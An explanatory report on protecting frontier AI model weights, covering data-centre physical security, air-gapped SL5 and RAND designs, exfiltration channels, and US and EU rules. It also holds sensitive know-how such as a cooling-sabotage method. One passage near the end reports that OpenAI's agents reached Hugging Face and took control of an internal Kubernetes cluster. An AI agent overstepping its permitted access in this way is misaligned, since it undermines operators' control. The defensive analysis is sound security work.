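Suppose a rack produces 120 kilowatts of heat and its cooling loop holds 100 litres of water. If an intruder stops the chillers while the pumps keep running, the water warms by about 1°C every 3.5 seconds, or by 30°C in under two minutes. The chips would normally slow down or switch off before they were damaged, but the job would stop. An intruder who did this every few days could waste a lot of computing time while making the stoppages look like cooling faults.

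The usual defence is to put the building's controllers on a separate network, with no route to it from offices or servers. The firms that maintain chillers and generators often want remote access, which the operator can limit to approved, recorded sessions through a bastion host. Temperature readings can leave the network through an outward data diode.

Completely separating the building's network from the servers' management network is difficult, however, because liquid-cooled servers may have to shut down when a sensor detects a leak, and the cooling system may need to know how hot the chips are. Passing a few fixed signals, such as "leak in rack 12", is safer than letting the two networks connect freely. Temperature cut-offs and pump settings that nobody can change over the network would also help if an intruder took over the controllers.

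The SL5 draft lists the isolation of shared power, cooling and fire suppression between red zones as an open question, and NIST's AI draft does not cover these systems, so operators have little AI-specific guidance on them so far.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A drone that landed nearby damaged a third, in Bahrain. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) quotes AWS as saying that the strikes caused structural damage and disrupted the power supply, and that water used to fight fires caused more damage. Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes* (2026).

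Iranian drone strikes knocked out two of the three availability zones (separate groups of data centres) in AWS's UAE region. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, called this the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, which also reports that Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that banking and payment services were among those that failed. Outside the region, the disruption was small compared with earlier AWS software failures.

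*Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE* notes that the US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, which suggests a possible military motive for the attacks. The military didn't disclose whether the attacks affected its work.

Fences, guards and cameras protect against intruders, but Chan points out that AWS didn't design them to stop missiles. AWS mainly protects against losing a building by having other buildings take over. But the zones in an AWS region are all within 100 kilometres of each other, close enough for one attack to hit several. AWS advised customers to move to other regions.

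An AI company can move inference to another site fairly easily if it already runs the model there. A training job needs thousands of connected accelerators, so it has to wait for another cluster and resume from a checkpoint stored at a safe distance. Each remote copy protects against destruction but also gives thieves another target.

A damaged building also loses much of its security against theft. Firefighters and repair crews can't wait for two cleared escorts, and intruders can bypass the vestibule through a broken wall. A company can prepare by encrypting stored weights and holding the keys at another site, so that it can withhold the keys if it loses control of the building. IAPS expects many AI data centres to be built outside the West, where it considers them especially vulnerable, so the choice of country also affects security.

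### Who may enter

The SL5 draft gives every job one of five sensitivity levels (SenL), based on the job's access to protected models and critical infrastructure. All employees fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the SF-86, which the US government uses for security clearances.

| Level | Checks and monitoring | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement and acceptance of monitoring |
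| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Verified interviews with the employee and referees | Reporting travel; accepting two-person approval |
| SenL-5, for people entrusted with weights | The same interviews, plus intensive monitoring of work on the most restricted systems | Special rules for weight custodians; restrictions after leaving |

The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. A private employer can't search intelligence files, and the draft acknowledges that adequate vetting may need government help. It doesn't resolve how to check foreign staff to an equivalent standard, or whether privacy laws in California and Illinois permit the monitoring.

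AI companies would lose many of their best researchers if they excluded foreign staff. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests adapting technology control plans, which firms in other industries have used for decades to manage foreign employees' access to export-controlled technology. Such plans include vetting.

Background checks can reveal debts or a criminal record, but they are much less likely to reveal that a foreign intelligence service recruited or threatened someone last month. The two-person rule partly addresses this risk, and NIST suggests rotating the pairs to make collusion harder.

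The rule also needs a lot of staff. Keeping two people in one hall around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or more than eight full-time employees before holidays and illness. Outside technicians who repair broken machines need escorts as well. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to weights to people numbering in the "low tens", which a company with several halls would soon exceed. Everyone in the hall can touch the machines that hold the weights, including people who don't need a login to them.

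### Checking what arrives

An attacker who tampers with equipment before delivery does not have to get past the fence, the guards or the vestibule. IAPS warns that attackers can tamper with cables, cooling and power systems as well as servers, and considers parts made in China especially risky. The law firm Wiley reports that US agencies have banned certain foreign-made data-centre equipment, but products made elsewhere can also contain hidden devices.

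Under the SL5 draft, a company ranks its suppliers by how critical their products are, assesses them continuously and passes its security requirements down to their subcontractors. It buys from approved manufacturers and, where it can, from more than one. These measures are realistic for cables or encryption devices, but the Foundation for American Innovation notes that buyers of accelerators have little bargaining power because so few companies make them.

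Before accepting a delivery, staff test a sample of the accelerators to confirm that the hardware protections the draft requires work. The draft calls for tamper protection inside the chips, and for physical inspection of critical components before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests.

Inspecting a random sample of servers is likely to detect widespread tampering but unlikely to find a single altered server. If a fraction *p* of the servers contain a hidden device and staff inspect *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, assuming inspection never misses a device. If an attacker has altered 25 servers in a cluster of 2,500, or 1%, inspecting 100 gives about a 63% chance of finding at least one, and inspecting 300 gives about 95%. If the attacker has altered only one server, inspecting 100 gives a 4% chance of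 finding it.

The company should inspect every one of the few machines whose compromise would matter most, such as key servers and the switches at the edge of a weight enclave, rather than rely on sampling. Taking whole racks apart is rarely practical. MIRI estimates that a destructive inspection of ten racks would cost tens of millions of dollars in hardware. Replacement parts and machines returning from repair also need checking, or an attacker could wait for a breakdown and use the repair to bring in compromised hardware.

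### Ordinary practice, cost and delay

Commercial data centres commonly have guards, fences, cameras and alarms. The international standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Data centre facilities and infrastructures* (2024), sorts a building's spaces into protection classes and sets levels of access control.

Many data centres spend 5% or less of their construction budget on physical security, and large companies sometimes spend less than 1%, according to the Security Industry Association (2025), a trade group for companies that sell such protection. Builders often cut security spending late in the design to save money, and operators may open one hall while construction continues next door, with workers and heavy equipment beside live racks. The trade group's members would gain from higher budgets, but its account of rushed construction is plausible given how fast AI companies are building.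 In July, the Security Industry Association (2026) published general principles, which it plans to follow with more detailed guidance.

The SL5 requirements go far beyond this, especially on emissions, cleared escorts and sealed rooms. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, states that current best practice at leading AI companies doesn't reach SL5. The team behind the draft is building mock SL5 data centres with some of these companies, according to a profile of a team member by MATS, a research training programme. No full-sized example seems to exist, so nobody can give a reliable price.

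MIRI estimates that the parts to shield a group of eight existing racks, worth $32 million, would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or only 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' value. For the earlier hypothetical cluster of 20,000 accelerators, with 72 in each rack, the total would be about $1.2 million to $5.3 million. But MIRI assumes mass production, leaves out guards and inspections, and accepts a leak of a few kilobits per second. It also designed the shielding for outside inspectors checking whether a data centre's owner is breaking an agreement. An owner who fears punishment has to avoid being caught even once, while a foreign thief may need to succeed only once. A leak of a few kilobits per second is tolerable for protecting weights, but an encryption key could get out at that rate in a fraction of a second.

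Time may limit builders more than money does. The US specification tells them to agree security plans with the approving official before they design the building, order materials or sign contracts. It also warns that prefabricated rooms advertised as meeting the standard may not pass without changes. IAPS argues that building security in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and is sometimes the only option.

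The SL5 Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. A company could probably introduce escorts, drive searches, port checks and stricter vetting in that time, although hiring enough cleared staff might take longer. It couldn't move the building away from a border, and it would struggle to seal and shield a hall full of running servers. A company that may need SL5 by 2028 therefore has to choose the site and wall construction now, but can leave more of the procedures until later.

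## Air-gapped designs against state attackers

An attacker with years to spare can search for a single gap between otherwise good security measures, so a company that fears the most capable states needs a design in which those measures work together. The SL5 Task Force has published a draft standard for the network on which a company develops its models, and RAND has published a design for a data centre that only runs finished models. Both designs severely limit contact with the outside world.

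### The SL5 draft and its attacker

Lisa Thiergart, Yoav Tzfati, Peter Wagstaff, Luis Cosio, Philip Reiner and a co-author listed only as Guy wrote *SL5 Standard for AI Security* for the Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025. They thank OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) for their contributions, but note that contributors don't necessarily endorse the standard.

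The Task Force assumes the strongest attacker on RAND's scale, which has 1,000 experts whose skills are years ahead of the public state of the art, years to work, and up to $1 billion to spend. The typical defender is a company close to automating its own AI research. The Task Force argues that such a company's best models are worth more for internal research than for serving customers, so the network that holds them doesn't need to be open to the public. The Task Force also counts misaligned models as insiders, although this version includes no measures specific to them.

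The March 2026 text is version 0.1 and covers only what takes years to prepare. Later versions are meant to add the rest, building on the US Defense Department's requirements for classified cloud systems. The Task Force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, but its host organisation, the Institute for Security and Technology, thinks that on the current course companies will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

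### A day's work inside the air gap

The SL5 network has no connection to any outside network, but it can include several data centres and offices. Its weight enclaves contain all work that needs direct access to protected weights, including training, inference and research into a model's internal workings. Each enclave must fit inside one facility, and no two enclaves may have a direct network connection to each other. The Task Force also calls the enclaves "air-gapped", though it uses the term rather loosely, because the rest of the SL5 network can send them code and requests through a controlled interface.

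This is much stricter than companies have been used to. According to the talk *Security*, developers sometimes still stored weights on researchers' own hardware, including laptops. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also recommends confining weights to a few buildings, but its reason is that inspectors can monitor how a model is used only if they know every place where it runs.

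Suppose a researcher in a San Francisco office wants a protected model to help her test a new training method. She works at a wired computer in a red zone, and her request travels over an encrypted link to the data centre and into the enclave. The model writes a plan and some code, and hardware limits how fast they can leave the enclave. The code runs outside the enclave on a confined physical or virtual machine with few privileges. The code doesn't need full human review because that machine has no direct access to the weights. To save bandwidth, the model can instead send only a short plan, and a less capable model in the wider network can write the code.

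If the method works, the researcher may want to train the protected model with it. Her code then has to enter an enclave that runs only approved software. Her colleagues test and sign the code first, and nobody may edit code interactively inside the enclave.

Outside data arrives in a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated filters look for poisoned training data and text written to manipulate a model, and hold back anything suspicious for a person to review. The Task Force concedes that even the best current filters aren't good enough against sophisticated attackers. It therefore wants companies to record which version of a filter checked each dataset, so that they can rescan the data when a better filter appears. The air gap protects better against theft than against sabotage, because the network has to keep taking in data that outsiders wrote.

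### RAND's inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (4 August 2026) describes a more specialised facility that does little besides run trained models at SL5. The design combines strictly separated partitions, data diodes and formally verified protocols for messages between partitions. In formal verification, engineers write an exact specification of what a component may do, then prove mathematically that its design never does anything else. Such proofs take a great deal of work for large programs, which is a good reason to leave out every feature the facility doesn't need.

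Comer and Young (2026) made similar choices in a March presentation, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*. (Comer works at RAND.) They used STPA, a safety engineering method in which analysts start with the losses an owner can't accept and work out what the system must never do. They listed the steps in running an AI data centre, removed the unnecessary ones and repeated the exercise.

Their final design is a custom-built facility that takes in questions and returns answers. It tolerates delays and interruptions, runs fixed software with no networking, restricts what people can bring in and has very few staff on site. They compare it to a factory.

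### A query in and an answer out

Engineers could arrange partitions and diodes in several ways. In one simple arrangement, an officer at an emergency agency might use the model like this:

1. The officer types a question at an input terminal, which converts it into plain text of limited length.
2. An inward diode carries the text to a checking partition. A small, verified component there discards any message that doesn't exactly match the permitted format.
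3. The inference partition, which holds the weights, receives the message and generates an answer. It has no link back to the input terminal.
4. The answer leaves through an outward diode. An output partition pads it to a standard length and releases it at a fixed time.
5. A separate terminal displays the answer.

An intruder who controls the input terminal can send hostile prompts but can't see the answers there, so they also need someone at the output. An intruder who takes over the inference partition is more dangerous, because they can hide parts of the weights in the wording of the answers. Format checks don't prevent this, because they only confirm that a message is plain text of the right length.

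Padding answers and releasing them at fixed times also prevents data from being hidden in their length and timing. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues propose a gateway that also removes data hidden in packet headers (*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, 2026). They designed it to help inspectors verify international AI agreements, and they estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

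Having few users is the strongest protection in this arrangement. An agency that receives 1,000 answers a day, each 2,000 characters long, takes out 2 megabytes daily. Even if every character were stolen data, extracting a terabyte would take more than 1,300 years.

### The two designs compared

| | SL5 draft | RAND's data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Main job | Research, training and internal use of models | Running trained models |
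| Software | Signed code in enclaves, freer experiments outside | Fixed and purpose-built |
| Crossing a boundary | Rate-limited interfaces, encrypted links between sites, drives for large transfers | Data diodes and formally verified protocols |
| Intended users | AI developers close to automating research | National security, emergency response and pilot projects |
| Readiness | Target of 2028 or 2029 | Buildable now, according to RAND |

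The designs also reflect a disagreement about method. Comer and Young believe that adding controls to general-purpose systems "has limited upside". The SL5 draft is much closer to that approach, since it adds requirements to NIST's general catalogue of controls. The Task Force defends the catalogue as well tested and easy to adopt for companies that already use it. RAND itself adapted 262 of the catalogue's controls for a lower security level in *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026), which aims to stop organised criminals and insiders and expects companies to introduce the controls within 6 to 12 months. Against the most capable states, a smaller and simpler system seems the better starting point, but only for a task as limited as answering questions, because research requires software that can be changed.

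RAND says its proposed data centre needs only proven technologies, although in 2024 it judged SL5 not yet achievable. The data centre's narrower purpose may explain part of the difference. The claim also applies only to the individual technologies. RAND still recommends detailed design and prototyping, so the complete facility remains unproven.

The accelerators are the most doubtful part of these designs. The Task Force considers today's chips inadequate for its enclaves. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, still lists a "secure weight module" as something to develop. This device would store the weights and do all the computation inside a tamper-resistant case, with a minimal interface enforced by hardware. It would apply roughly the same design as RAND's data centre to a single machine.

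### Slower research, harder updates

Researchers on the SL5 network couldn't work from home or look things up online from the computer they program on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protections for research know-how to also affect remote work, travel and communication.

The ban on interactive coding would probably hurt research into a model's internal workings most. A researcher normally looks at a result, changes two lines of code and tries again a minute later. If testing and signing took an hour, she would get about eight attempts in a working day. Training would suffer when something breaks. If 20,000 accelerators sit idle for four hours until a repair is approved, the company loses 80,000 accelerator-hours.

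The Task Force's main answer is to leave as much work as possible outside the enclaves, where researchers can try new code quickly. It also asks companies only to prepare for SL5 now, so that they can switch it on within six months (the Institute for Security and Technology says three to six). The forum post *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* gives examples of preparation that barely disrupts researchers' work. A company could lay extra network cables without using them, or record which websites employees need, with their consent, to find out what an air gap would break.

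Preparing buildings and cables early makes sense, but delaying the switch to a full air gap is riskier because a theft of weights during those months can't be undone. A company may also not know six months ahead which model will need the protection, so it would have to decide from a forecast of its next model's abilities. It is also hard to say how much the full air gap would slow research, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have published the results of its air-gapped trials.

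Updates are a bigger problem for RAND's design, which fixes the software in advance. If someone finds a flaw in the inference program, engineers have to correct it, verify any affected component again and bring the new version in under strict physical controls. Until then, a prompt might be able to trigger the flaw. The isolation limits what an attacker can do with it, and small programs have fewer flaws. A new model may also need different software, so the facility could be running an older model than the public uses. An emergency service might accept that in return for a system that behaves the same way every day.

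### Training at more than one site

Limits on data leaving an enclave make it very hard to train one model in two places. The earlier hypothetical model had a trillion weights of two bytes each. Even if each site averaged its own gradients first, it would have to send the other site 2 terabytes at every training step. If a step takes 10 seconds, the sites need a link of 1.6 terabits per second. At the 250 kilobits per second discussed earlier, one exchange would take two years.

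The alternative is to carry encrypted drives between the sites. Drives holding two terabytes fit in a pocket, but with one exchange a day, each site would complete 8,640 steps before comparing results, and the sites' copies of the model would diverge.

The Task Force's speculative example of daily exchanges involves reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. This suits daily exchanges better than ordinary training does, because each site can generate many attempts without contacting the other. But by the end of the day, the sites would be learning from attempts by an outdated model. The Task Force acknowledges that distributed training may be impossible under its rules and asks for other ideas.

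Another option is to allow a fast link and inspect its traffic. A comment on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* suggests treating each cluster as an "island" and sampling traffic from its fibres at random, so that the owner can't predict which fibre an inspector will check. This could help an inspector verify what a company is training. It would be less effective against theft, because weights and gradients look alike and some of the data would have left before anyone noticed.

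### Can anyone secure a long-distance link?

Even without shared training, the researcher in San Francisco needs a connection to the data centre. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* requires at least two encryptors in series on every link between sites. These devices encrypt everything that leaves one site, and matching devices decrypt it at the other. The two must come from different manufacturers, which the NSA calls the "Rule of Two", so that a flaw in one product leaves the other's encryption intact. Each must meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US standard for encryption modules. The NSA certifies stronger encryptors for government work, and the Task Force hasn't decided whether the commercial ones are good enough.

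If an attacker had a 1% chance of breaking each of the two encryptors, and the breaks were independent, the chance of breaking both would be 0.01%. They are unlikely to be fully independent, because two manufacturers may buy the same chip or copy the same open-source code, and one careless administrator may hold the keys to both devices. Encryption also doesn't hide when packets travel, so a compromised machine inside could signal to someone watching the cable by varying when it sends them.

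The encryptors also "fail closed", meaning a broken one stops all traffic. A link with two encryptors at each end needs all four to work. If each works 99.9% of the time and they fail independently, the link is down for about 35 hours a year. The Task Force still has to decide how to provide spares safely.

Another difficulty is that the draft's rule on protected cabling for weight-enclave traffic, read strictly, covers even the model's encrypted answers to San Francisco, which may have to cross a continent. Elsewhere the Task Force recommends such cabling for "nearby connections", so it may not have meant the rule to cover remote offices.

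One of the three open questions that the Task Force considers most important is whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a state. If no one can, researchers who use protected models would have to work beside the data centre. That would be inconvenient for companies that want to build data centres wherever they can get power and permits.

### No public customers

The SL5 network can't serve the public, so a company that sells access to a model has to run that model somewhere else, with less protection. The Task Force replies that the most valuable models will do their work internally. This is plausible for a company that has automated much of its research, but less so for one that still relies on sales to the public to pay for its next cluster. A company could keep its best model in an enclave and sell a weaker one, but once it puts the better model on public servers, a thief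 can attack those servers instead of the enclave.

RAND accepts that its design isn't for general use, but its intended customers may welcome the isolation. *Securing Intelligence*, an MIT Lincoln Laboratory report (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), recommends air-gapped AI for defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure because cloud providers can see their customers' questions. Cutting the outside connection in such a facility helps protect both the developer's weights and the customer's questions.

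IAPS points out that developers are likely to spend too little on preventing theft, because some of the harm would fall on national security and other companies. A government that wants SL5 may have to pay for some of it.

### Location as one check among several

Both designs depend heavily on where people and machines are, but this conflicts with zero trust less than it appears to. Zero trust rejects location as a sufficient reason to allow a connection, and in the SL5 network the right location is necessary but not sufficient.

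On an ordinary zero-trust network, a thief with a researcher's password can try it from anywhere, and the network relies on the decision point to refuse access. The SL5 network has no login page that the thief can reach. An attacker would first have to get into a red zone, so a flaw in the decision point would not be enough by itself.

Now suppose a bribed technician is already in the red zone and connects a small computer to the network. The technician has passed the location check, but the SL5 draft has others:

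| Check | Control | What the technician still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in an enclave prove their identity and firmware to each other | IA-3 | Pass the computer off as an accelerator |
| Chips encrypt the data they exchange | SC-8(1) | Read weights or gradients from a tapped cable |
| A controlled boundary surrounds each enclave | SC-7(21) | Reach the weights from elsewhere in the network |
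| Enclaves run only approved, signed software | CM-7(5) | Start a copying program |
| Two people authorise work on weights, including a custodian with the highest clearance | AC-3(2) | Order an export alone |

These checks are more limited outside the enclaves. The draft's rule on device identity covers only accelerators inside the enclaves, and its rule on information flow (AC-4) deals mainly with screening outside data. The Task Force expects existing high-security standards to cover the rest. A company that adopted only the controls in version 0.1 would therefore have much weaker protection for its research code than for its weights.

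RAND's design seems to apply the same principle more rigidly. Even a message from a neighbouring partition has to follow the verified protocol. The rules are fixed in advance, so they can't adapt to a stolen account as a policy decision point can, but an intruder also has no live decision service to take over.

A company running zero trust behind an air gap can't use an outside identity service, so it has to run its own. Software updates and lists of newly discovered flaws have to pass through the staging area, so a decision about whether a computer is safe may rest on information several days old.

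Srinivasan and Vasu (2026), in *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing*, combine the two ideas differently. They put the model in an isolated terminal that receives data over a one-way broadcast and its session keys through a separate optical channel. The terminal sends nothing back to an outside network, which protects the user's questions well. But the design would be a poor way to keep weights secret, because every terminal has to contain a copy of the model. Srinivasan and Vasu have applied for a patent on parts of the design, so they have a commercial interest in it.

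### An air gap without inner checks

An operator who relies on the air gap alone has a very strong perimeter around a network where everyone inside is trusted. That would be especially unwise in the SL5 network, because models there are expected to write and run experiments that no person has fully reviewed, so some untrusted code will routinely be inside. A complete air gap would have kept OpenAI's agents from reaching Hugging Face in July, but it wouldn't have stopped them from taking control of a Kubernetes cluster at OpenAI.

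Chinese state hackers have stayed undetected in critical US networks for months or years, according to IAPS. If every machine accepted connections from every other, a state attacker who got in through an infected update could spread slowly and cause few refused requests that anyone might notice. The attacker could then wait for a routine transfer and copy the weights onto a drive that staff were about to carry out of the building. To prevent this, the two people who approve the transfer need a trustworthy way to check what is on the drive.

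## What laws, standards and company policies require

A company may isolate its model weights because a law or customer contract requires it, a standard recommends it, or the company has publicly promised to do so. Most of the main rules describe what a company should protect and let it decide how to design its network.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | What it requires for weights or isolation | In force | Who checks |
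|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (law) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure | August 2025; fines possible from August 2026 | EU AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Companies that sign it | Listed protections, or others that achieve the same aims | August 2025 | EU AI Office |
| California SB 53 (law) | Large frontier developers | A published framework that covers the security of unreleased weights | January 2026 | State emergency office and Attorney General |
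| New York RAISE Act (law) | Large frontier developers | The same, described "in detail" | 1 January 2027 | Financial services department and Attorney General |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Large frontier developers | The same, plus a yearly independent audit | Framework and audits from 1 January 2028 | Outside auditor and Attorney General |
| US chip export licences (law) | Exporters and their customers | Conditions set case by case | With each licence | US Commerce Department |
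| White House accord (promise) | Six technology companies | Internal controls and an outside auditor | Signed 29 September 2026 | The auditor; no court can enforce it |
| NIST SP 800-53 (standard) | US agencies and many contractors; optional for others | A catalogue of controls, including boundary protection | Now | Government assessors or customers |
| ISO 27001 and SOC 2 (standards, often contract terms) | Companies that choose them or whose customers insist | Controls within a scope the company sets | Now | Outside auditors |
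| Safety policies (promises) | The company that wrote the policy | Anything from general wording to a RAND level | When the company decides | Mostly the company itself |

### The European duty

The EU AI Act requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a general-purpose model with systemic risk and for its physical infrastructure, which includes the data centre. The Act doesn't define "adequate". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

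The Code of Practice of July 2025 is more specific. Stelling and colleagues explain that a company can use it to demonstrate compliance with the Act. A company that does so must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and name the attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. This requirement is close to RAND's SL3.

The Code pairs objectives with measures. The measures for keeping intruders off the network include zero-trust architecture and separate guest networks. For unreleased weights, it lists a register of every device that stores them, encryption in storage and in transit, and confidential computing where appropriate. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

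Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to Meta if it offers such a model in the EU.

### Three American states

The three state laws share a template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Their main duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and has yearly revenue above $500 million, including its affiliates' revenue. According to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, but analysts project that about 30 will by 2027. Each law also covers developers based outside the state if people in the state can use their models.

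Such a developer must publish and follow a safety framework that covers ten topics, including the cybersecurity practices that "secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders. The same wording appears in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* and *California SB 53* (2025), the copy of the Californian law in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy. New York's text requires more detail than the other two. The governor signed its amended form in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

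None of the three laws requires segmentation, zero trust or a limit on outgoing data. A company could probably comply by briefly describing modest protections. The states can fine a company up to $1 million for first breaking its own framework, and New York and Illinois can seek up to $3 million for a later violation. This gives companies a reason to promise little. A company that promises a hardware rate limit on every weight enclave risks a fine if a single limit is missing, but it is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise of "industry-standard security". Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what counts as violating a framework under the Californian law.

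The laws also do not define "unreleased". Customers may use a model every day although its weights have never left the company. The natural reading is that those weights are still unreleased, but a company could argue that the duty ends when it makes the model available to customers. The duty would then not cover the copies on inference servers, which are the ones closest to the public.

A cloud company that only rents out machines isn't a frontier developer under these laws, even if its servers hold the weights. The developer has to require isolation in its contract with the cloud company.

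The state laws' rules on reporting theft are weaker still. Unauthorised access to weights or theft of them is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A foreign intelligence service could therefore copy a complete model and run it secretly for years without triggering the rule. According to IAPS, OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had no link to a foreign government. The state laws probably wouldn't require a company to report a similar breach today. By contrast, signatories of the EU Code must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights, within five days.

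The deadline for reporting a qualifying incident is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. In all three states, this falls to 24 hours if there is a danger of imminent death or serious injury.

Illinois adds a yearly independent audit for large developers. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* gives January 2027 as the law's effective date, but the framework and audit duties start a year later. The developer must hire an auditor with whom it has no other financial ties, and can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can read the unredacted framework, though the company may require this to happen on its premises and restrict note-taking. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

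The auditor mainly judges whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law's framework and transparency duties. If the framework is weak, the company could pass without anyone checking whether its network would stop a thief. The law also calls for experience with experts in frontier model safety but doesn't mention network security, which is a different skill.

New York does not require audits, but its new office in the Department of Financial Services can write regulations and could use them to ask companies for more information about how they protect weights. In all three states, companies can redact what they publish to protect their cybersecurity, so the public may learn little about network design even from a thorough framework.

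### Federal policy without a federal duty

The US government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (AGORA, 2025) applies mainly to the government itself. It calls for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, chiefly for military and intelligence work. According to Wiley, NIST's draft SP 800-239 carries out that call. Following the draft is voluntary.

An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary review of frontier models before release (PPC Land, *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides how much training computation brings a model within the scheme. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration's approach, reported that officials finished the detailed framework in early August but didn't publish it.

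Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the rulebook would keep models under review in high-security environments for 30 days, with detailed access logs and limits on the company's own employees. Because the text is secret, outsiders can't tell what counts as a high-security environment. In a letter of 9 September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the president to release it.

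Export controls give the US government more power over data centres abroad. The AI Diffusion rule of January 2025 would have made security standards a condition of many large chip shipments and restricted exports of some closed models' weights. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025, just before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule. The department can still attach conditions to individual licences. In November 2025 it approved chip sales to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, provided they met what it called rigorous security and reporting requirements.

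IAPS argues that a dedicated standard for AI data centres would give governments specific requirements to write into such licences. Without one, two buyers could meet "rigorous" requirements in quite different ways. The government can also apply export controls to a model itself. In June 2026 it did so with Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, forcing the company to withdraw public access, according to the Center for American Progress.

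In the non-binding White House accord of 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described the arrangement as a way for them to "self-police". An auditor could use the accord to examine how a company isolates its model weights, though a company that refused would be embarrassed but not penalised.

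### What the usual standards leave out

Because the law gives so little detail, companies rely on general security standards such as NIST's SP 800-53. ISO 27001 sets out how an organisation should manage its information security, and outside bodies certify organisations that meet it. In a SOC 2 report, an auditor covers up to five subjects, which TechTarget lists as security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

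The Foundation for American Innovation compared these and several other standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models and has a single owner and tenant. It found that the standards weren't designed for this setting, although many of their controls remain essential. It describes the gaps for the group as a whole, so a particular gap may be wider in one standard than in another.

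An auditor applying these standards to an AI data centre might ask where the company inspects traffic between segments. The company can show a firewall at the edge, but most of its traffic moves between accelerators on a network with no inspection points. The auditor might then ask for the list of critical data. The standards don't name weights, checkpoints or training runs as assets, so the company may have listed customer records and treated its checkpoints as ordinary backups.

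An auditor would treat the management network as one system among many, although an intruder there could reach the whole cluster. The auditor would finally ask for the incident plan, but standard plans have no agreed terms for weight theft, checkpoint tampering or sabotage of a training run. They also tend to assume that staff can disconnect a suspicious machine with little disruption, but in an AI cluster this may stop thousands of others.

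Another weakness of ISO 27001 and SOC 2 is that the company sets the scope. A genuine certificate can cover the customer-facing service but not the training cluster. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers*, written for a voluntary set of AI controls, therefore tells auditors to confirm that outside audits cover training environments and data pipelines. Anyone relying on a developer's certificate has reason to check the same thing.

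Until a dedicated standard exists, the Foundation for American Innovation recommends starting with NIST's high-impact controls and documenting where the accelerator and management networks need substitute controls. The high-impact controls are stricter than the moderate set that NIST uses for supercomputers. Companies should also treat checkpoint stores as highly privileged systems and put the management network in the most protected tier.

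The trade association TIA promotes two of its own standards in *Securing AI Data Centers with Integrated Standards*. ANSI/TIA-942-C is a building standard that includes physical security, and SCS 9001 covers supply chains. TIA acknowledges that no single standard covers every case.

### Standards as contract terms

A voluntary standard becomes binding when a customer writes it into a contract. Wiley notes that procurement rules and FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services, made SP 800-53 compulsory for many federal contractors in this way. AI companies likewise write standards into their suppliers' contracts. Coalfire, which sells compliance services and so gains from such demands, lists ISO 27001, SOC 2 and NIST control sets among the terms vendors should expect.

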